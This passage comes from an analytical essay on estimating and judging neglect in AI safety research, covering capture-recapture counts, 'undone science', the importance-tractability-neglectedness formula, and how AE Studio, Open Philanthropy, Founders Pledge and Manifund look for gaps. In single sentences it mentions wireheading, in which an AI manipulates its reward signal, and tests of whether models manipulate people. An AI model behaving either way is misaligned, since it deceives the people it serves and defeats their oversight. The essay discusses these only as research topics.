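
> 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

This suggests that only five agendas are missing from both lists. But the calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agenda more likely to be on the other. In practice, famous agendas will probably be on both, and obscure ones may well be on neither. The next table shows a field of 100 agendas that would produce the same two lists.

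| | Well-known agendas | Obscure agendas | All agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the field | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| On the first list | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| On the second list | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| On both lists | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| On neither list | 2 | 28 | 30 |

The simple estimate is still 75, but the lists miss 30 agendas instead of five, and 28 of those are obscure. Both lists look more complete than they are because they overlap heavily on well-known agendas.

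Separate estimates for the two groups would give the right answer here, since 52 × 45 ÷ 39 is 60 and 8 × 5 ÷ 1 is 40. But the second estimate depends on a single shared agenda. If the lists had shared two obscure agendas, it would be 20, and if they had shared none, there would be no estimate. The surveyor would also need a way to decide which agendas were obscure.

Surveyors who copy from each other make the estimate too low as well, because copying increases the overlap. The 2025 shallow review's taxonomy was partly based on the 2024 one, so comparing those two editions would reveal little about what both had missed. Inconsistent names make the estimate too high. If the surveyor failed to recognise five of the 40 shared agendas because their names differed between the lists, the counted overlap would be 35 and the estimate would rise to about 86. The method also can't estimate the number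 of problems that nobody has started to work on, because agenda lists leave them out.

### Undone science

Sociologists call research that institutions neglect "undone science". In *Science Studies and Activism*, Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) described the problem as the possible systematic distortion of a field's whole research portfolio. They suggested several causes, including shared cultural assumptions, the exclusion of affected people from decisions about science, and the momentum of existing research. One of their examples was green chemistry, which replaces hazardous solvents and ingredients with safer ones. They argued that it was advancing more slowly than technology and money allowed, partly because almost nobody outside a small community knew what was possible. They acknowledged that nobody can prove conclusively that a portfolio is unbalanced, because there is no formula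 for the correct balance of research.

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) defined its title term as research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored, but that social movements or civil society groups often consider worth doing. The paper compared four case studies, based mainly on interviews and fieldwork. In one, people living near refineries and chemical plants in the United States collected air samples with cheap devices called buckets. A bucket takes in air for a few minutes, so residents could use it during a flare or an accident, when pollution was at its worst. But official standards limit average pollution over hours or years, so regulators could reject the residents' comparisons with the legal limit.

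In Norco, Louisiana, Shell Chemical began extensive air monitoring in 2002 after residents had found very high concentrations of toxic compounds. But the monitoring measured long-term averages, so the effects of short peaks remained unknown. A surveyor who counted air-monitoring projects would have recorded more effort, even though the new project didn't answer the residents' question. A case study of Norco revealed this because the researcher had volunteered with the residents' allies and knew what the residents wanted to find out.

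Case studies can also uncover gaps that a field's own experts wouldn't list. In a dispute over chlorine-based chemicals, North American regulators assessed substances one at a time. Critics argued that nobody could test many thousands of chemicals this way, and that industry should develop chlorine-free alternatives. If asked about neglected research, a regulator might have named more chemicals to test. Frickel and colleagues conclude that such a gap can go unmentioned until somebody challenges the usual approach.

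In another of the studies, interviewers asked 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about topics they considered off limits and research they had decided against. One worked only with simpler animals such as mice and fruit flies, because experiments on primates might attract violent activists. Researchers who studied alcohol said that trials teaching alcoholics to drink in moderation were politically taboo. Databases of papers and grants don't record studies that researchers decided not to propose.

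The interviewers chose fields to reveal the range of experiences, so the method can't show how common such decisions are. Frickel and colleagues also say they can't tell from four cases whether the findings apply to other sciences. Groups disagree about what research is missing. Some breast cancer campaigners wanted more research into environmental causes, while many in a large British charity thought choosing research topics was best left to scientists.

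Complaints from outside a field can also draw attention to a neglected problem. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* describes how rare diseases received little research for a long time, until patient associations drew attention to them. A problem with future AI systems may not have harmed anyone yet, so there may be no similar group to complain about it. Where a group does complain, a paper count may seem to contradict it, because undone science often exists alongside much more industry-funded research supporting a product's safety, according to *Symposium*, an article on reproductive medicine.

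Comments under Dai's post suggest two places where a case study of AI safety could start. One commenter claimed that fear of advancing AI capabilities had kept people from exploring new alignment ideas. Another was more worried about the capabilities, and thought the question would be hard to study without bias. Interviewers could ask researchers which projects they had dropped and what they had been afraid of, though the answers couldn't establish which effect was larger. A third comment quoted a philosopher who considered a set of philosophical problems in alignment important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. Interviewers could ask philosophers whether they had turned to other subjects for that reason, and employers and funders whether they had ever rejected such work.

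## From low attention to a claim of neglect

A survey can show that few people work on a problem, but calling the problem neglected also requires arguing that more people working on it would do a lot of good. Charitable funders and careers advisers often make that argument with a framework of three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula, using "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability.

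### The formula

The essay *Against neglectedness*, which criticises the framework, sets out 80,000 Hours' three definitions, which amount to this:

- scale: the good that comes from solving each 1% of the problem
- solvability: how much of the problem a 1% rise in resources would solve
- neglectedness: the percentage that one more person or dollar would add to current resources

Written as fractions, the three multiply like this:

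> (good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ growth in resources) × (growth in resources ÷ extra person or dollar)

The share solved and the growth in resources both cancel, which leaves:

> good done ÷ extra person or dollar

In the formula, "neglectedness" means only that current effort is small. A problem gets less effort than it deserves when the product of all the factors is high.

Suppose problems A and B are equally tractable, so that doubling the number of researchers would solve the same fraction of each. A has 200 researchers and an importance of 100, while B has 10 researchers and an importance of 20. One more researcher increases A's workforce by 0.5% and B's by 10%. Since tractability is equal, a funder can compare the problems by dividing each one's importance by its number of researchers.

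| Problem | Importance | Researchers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| B, as counted | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| B, with 50 people the survey missed | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |

By the original count, an additional researcher would do four times as much good on B as on A. But if 50 more people already work on B and call it by names the surveyor didn't search for, the additional researcher would do more good on A.

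The two problems tie when B has 40 researchers, so the survey must have missed more than three quarters of the people working on B to get the order wrong. McAleese's total for 2022 was much more accurate than that, since he later raised it by only 29%. Estimates for single agendas could be that far off, since the range for AI control runs from 5 to 50 FTEs. The order also depends on tractability. If doubling the workforce solved only a quarter as much of B as of A, the problems would tie even with the original count.

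80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten. B's fourfold lead equals about 1.2 points, and A's lead after the correction about 0.35. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of 3 points (roughly a factor of 30) or less as a close call. By that standard, the difference between A and B in either version of the table would be too small to decide where to send the next researcher.

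A surveyor can also produce a high score by accident, by dividing the importance of a broad problem by the headcount of a narrow one. Suppose ten of A's 200 researchers study one kind of deception. Dividing A's whole importance by those ten gives 10, twenty times A's real score. 80,000 Hours warns that both figures must describe the same problem. It adds that even when they do, carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so someone with a favourite problem could improve its score by defining it more narrowly.

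80,000 Hours also makes a rough allowance for unidentified researchers by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem, however obscure, unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. Its scoring table gives $1 million a year the same score as ten full-time staff, so a problem with one known researcher is scored as if it had ten.

### When the next researcher adds less, or nothing

Dividing by the number of researchers assumes diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the most promising projects, so later arrivals achieve less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort produces the same progress. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would then achieve as much as going from 200 to 400.

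The formula fails if a problem needs a minimum team size. Suppose a project can't produce any results with fewer than five people, and two people work on it now. The formula gives a very high score to hiring a third, but the third person achieves nothing unless two more follow. A funder should compare the cost of hiring all three with what a team of five would achieve. The formula also can't be used when nobody works on a problem, because the percentage increase from zero to one is undefined.

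80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales but is unsure, because the first person to study a problem also finds out whether it is worth studying. Even finding that an idea is hopeless saves the next funder money. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely within organisations than across a whole problem area.

### Other reasons for a low count

Low effort is a good sign only if people are neglecting the problem for bad reasons, as 80,000 Hours points out. Its example is ageing, which causes a huge amount of ill health. Few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists believe this is very hard.

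Even an accurate low count has several possible explanations, and a funder should respond to each differently.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is unimportant | People who can explain it well still see no route to serious harm | Fund something else |
| Nobody can make progress yet | Several capable people tried and got stuck at the same point | Wait for a new idea, or pay for a short look |
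| It depends on earlier work | Researchers name the result or tool they need | Fund the earlier work |
| Someone has solved it | Current systems pass demanding tests, and outsiders can't break the solution | Pay for occasional checks |
| Ordinary engineers do the work | Product teams can describe what they do about it | Find out what they leave undone |
| The work could do harm | Researchers say they held back for that reason | Assess the danger before funding |
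| Few people recognise the problem | People can't describe it, but change their minds after an explanation | Pay for a clear explanation, then research |

In a footnote to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai paraphrases an argument by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback. The argument is that people may need to align current models before they can work out how to align far more capable ones, so human-feedback research was worth doing for the knowledge and skills it built up. If Christiano was right, it could have made sense for few people to work on the harder problem at first. Dai questions how much the harder problem depends on work with current models, and asks whether even less legible problems would have been safer and more valuable to work on.

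When ordinary engineers do much of the work on a problem, a surveyor can easily correct for them twice. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who are deliberately working on the problem, and accounts for everyone else by lowering the solvability score. Suppose the 50 people missing from B's count are product engineers whose work is as useful as the researchers'. Doubling the 10 researchers would then increase total effort by only a sixth. The surveyor can divide B's importance by all 60 people, or divide it by the 10 researchers and multiply by a sixth. Either method gives a score of 0.33. Dividing by 60 and also multiplying by a sixth gives about 0.06, which makes B look far too crowded.

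### Dai's answer to "neglected for good reason"

The commenter who suspected that many problems on a list would be "neglected for good reason" was replying to Dai. Dai answered with links to some alignment problems that philosophers could work on and to the philosopher's comment about AI researchers' lack of interest in them. Dai took this lack of interest as a sign that the problems were illegible.

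AI researchers' low interest in these problems is weak evidence of neglect, because they would show just as little interest if they understood the problems and considered them minor, hopeless or premature. The philosopher's comment also raised the question of difficulty. In *On What Matters*, Derek Parfit tried hard to persuade other philosophers of his view of ethics, but few agreed, which the commenter attributed largely to differences in basic intuitions. The commenter had seriously considered working on such questions but chose something else, partly for these reasons.

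The commenter then argued more specifically that the problems were neglected because most of them could wait until after somebody had built AGI, provided that the AGI was corrigible, meaning that it accepted correction. Dai replied with a link to an earlier comment of his about morality. The commenter agreed that somebody would still have to decide when and how to correct a corrigible AI, and that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones, but suspected that this problem was more tractable than Dai assumed.

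An interviewer could test Dai's explanation by asking AI researchers to describe one of these problems in their own words and then say why they don't work on it. Researchers who can describe the problem but think it can wait don't have a blind spot, though their judgement may be wrong. If most of them can't describe it, Dai's explanation becomes more likely. To test whether the problems can wait, someone would have to look for philosophical decisions that developers must make before or while they build AGI and that would be hard to reverse later.

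### Effort that hasn't arrived yet

A count covers only current researchers, but someone who joins a problem now will share it with everyone who joins later. 80,000 Hours has no general method for this, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today. Suppose B, which has 10 researchers now, averages 100 over the next five years, while A stays at 200. B's score over that period is then 0.2, below A's 0.5. This average ignores timing. The first ten people might be worth much more than the rest if they work out what the others should do or finish something before a deadline.

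One way to choose projects is to take advantage of such delays. A commenter on Dai's post described a 2023 talk in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris explained how he decides what to work on. As the commenter understood it, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies don't recognise yet but probably will by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI. The research would then be ready when the companies wanted it.

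The commenter contrasted this with Dai's view that decision-makers may never recognise certain philosophical problems in time. If Dai is right, little future work on these problems will happen unless someone persuades people to do it, so the case for starting now is stronger. Another commenter expected AI companies to have good reason to solve any philosophical problem that limited their systems' value. These predictions affect B's score more than whether it has 10 or 15 researchers today.

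A problem that many people work on can still need more effort. If A's importance were 1,000 instead of 100, it would score 5 with 200 researchers, more than twice B's score. The kind of effort a problem needs may also change. Manifund says in *Regranting in 2026* that everyone expects a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to reach AI safety soon, but that good opportunities are scarce. If so, a problem that needs money this year could need people and workable projects next year.

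### AE Studio's many attempts

AE Studio uses neglect as a criterion for choosing research. In December 2023, when it was a software consultancy of about 150 people, it published ten ideas that it considered plausible and under-explored. One was to study how brains produce empathy and other prosocial behaviour, and to build something similar into AI. Others were to train AI on signals from people's brains and to persuade governments to fund alignment research.

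AE Studio also speculated about why others had overlooked the work on prosocial behaviour. Researchers might confuse learning from neuroscience with assuming that AGI will imitate the brain, and a field full of mathematicians and computer scientists might see little of the latest cognitive science. Both would be bad reasons to ignore the idea, so they support the claim of neglect better than a low count alone. Interviews could show whether these explanations are true.

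AE Studio's case for trying many ideas rests on a simple calculation:

> chance that at least one approach is crucial = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here *p* is each approach's chance of being crucial and *n* is the number of approaches. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one is crucial is 63% for 100 approaches and more than 99% for 1,000. But nobody has measured *p*. If it is 0.1%, the chance for 100 approaches falls to about 10%. AE Studio's own ten ideas would also give about a 10% chance, even at 1% each. The calculation treats the ideas as independent, which AE Studio acknowledges is a simplification. Three of the ten rely on brain–computer interfaces, so all three could fail if that technology developed too slowly.

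The calculation supports trying a variety of approaches, but it doesn't favour neglected ones over popular ones, since 100 popular approaches at 1% each would also give 63%. To prefer neglected ideas, AE Studio must again assume diminishing returns, so that a researcher adds more to an idea few people have tried. It also needs enough people to try each idea properly. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the programme has 15 full-time equivalent staff, which, spread over 100 approaches, gives each approach about eight weeks of one person's time per year. Of the three papers it lists, only the one on self-other overlap, a way of making a model represent itself and others similarly, clearly belongs to one of the original ten ideas.

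*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a response to the plan, argued that this kind of assessment should also consider the risk that success does harm. It warned in particular that training on brain signals could lead to wireheading, in which an AI manipulates its reward signal instead of doing what people want. AE Studio shared this concern. It replied that its own contribution to the risk of making AI more capable would probably be negligible, because so many people were already doing this. In the same discussion, a reply that appears to come from AE Studio's side conceded that "some approaches are neglected for a good reason".

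AE Studio still argues that talent and money concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas. It now also wants alignment methods that make models more capable, so that developers keep these methods when they improve a model. But companies would also have a commercial reason to develop such methods without outside help. 80,000 Hours' rules of thumb include asking whether markets would solve a problem anyway, and markets seem more likely to produce these methods than ones that only make a model safer.

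### How funders use gaps

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical safety listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where proposals would face a high bar. The funder said that it chose areas where it thought research would offer high leverage, and that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. An area's absence from the list is therefore no sign that the funder considered it well served or unimportant.

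Two of the three areas with a high bar were conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A researcher whose problem has no agreed name would probably have applied under one of these. Open Philanthropy may have had good reason to be strict, since it described reasoning well about such risks as extremely challenging. But if illegible problems are common, a call like this would fund few of them. Open Philanthropy was more willing to fund work on gaps within familiar subjects. For example, it wanted methods that went beyond sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied approach to finding what a model represents internally.

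The call was also partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. Publishing the number of good applications in each area would help others interpret a shortage of grants. Many good applications and few awards would suggest a lack of money, while few applications would suggest that the funder had to find or train people first.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since moved towards finding gaps itself. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed in January 2026, with a note that staff would spend more time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". On the technical side, MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises fellowships in which fellows may assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of new projects, interview outside experts, and pitch neglected work to possible grantees. This could fill gaps that nobody would have applied to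 work on, but it also makes the field depend more on one funder's view of what is missing.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants totalling about $1.16 million by naming two gaps. The first is that regulators lack the means to test AI models for the right risks. The second is that governments could dismantle the testing institutions, or those institutions could duplicate one another's work. FAR.AI and Apart Research together received $700,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. The tests were for the EU AI Office, which was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

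Founders Pledge says that Google is the only major AI company to track manipulation as a formal capability in its published safety framework, and that the EU AI Office has a duty to enforce standards on manipulation but lacks the capacity. This is more useful than a low headcount, which Founders Pledge doesn't give, because it explains why the gap exists and who would use the work. But FAR.AI might have done the tests without the new grant, since it had already announced more than $30 million in commitments. If donors had reserved that money for other projects, the grant probably made a difference.

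Another of the grants shows how a busy area can have a gap. Founders Pledge says that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of safety and governance organisations each tracked the event and prepared their own response, duplicating effort and sending contradictory messages. It gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that runs coordination groups across about 130 organisations. Founders Pledge thought the area had too few people whose job was to coordinate the others, even though a headcount would have made it look crowded.

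### Whether looking for gaps leads to better projects

AE Studio and Founders Pledge explain their choices but don't compare the results with those of projects in popular areas. Manifund does review its early grants, and its main example is the $143,000 it gave Timaeus in 2023. Manifund estimates that if the grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of its whole regranting programme to date. It argues that because giving depends on rare successes, a few of them can prove the programme's value.

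The estimate measures how much money later funders gave, which may have little to do with how much Timaeus reduced the risk from AI. Manifund also chose which grants to discuss based on their success. It suggests that Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 as measured by money raised later, because the later grant to Resolution, which Timaeus had joined, was much larger than most. Even a comparison of research results would be weak evidence of neglect, because Manifund's regrantors choose projects for many reasons, including personal knowledge of the applicant.

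A better test would begin with proposals that reviewers consider equally good, some in crowded areas and others in areas with few researchers. The funder would choose among them at random, then a few years later ask experts who don't know how it chose to judge the results. The comparison would have to include the failures, and it would need many projects, because if one in a hundred matters, a group of ten will usually contain none.

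Publishing a map of the field could draw people to agendas with few researchers or put them off. A funder may see an agenda with one researcher as an opportunity, while a newcomer may see no jobs and nobody to learn from. Someone looking for a mentor could reasonably choose reverse engineering, which has 100 or more FTEs, over tiling agents, even if tiling agents needed another person more.

Comparing the 2025 review with its next edition would be a start, but the smallest agendas might appear to grow even if nobody joined them. Some have low counts because the team missed papers, and it probably won't miss as many for those agendas next time. The team could reduce this error by repeating the search for both years with the same method. A fellowship could run a cleaner test by showing a random half of its applicants how many people work on each problem before they choose a subject, and comparing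 the two groups' choices.
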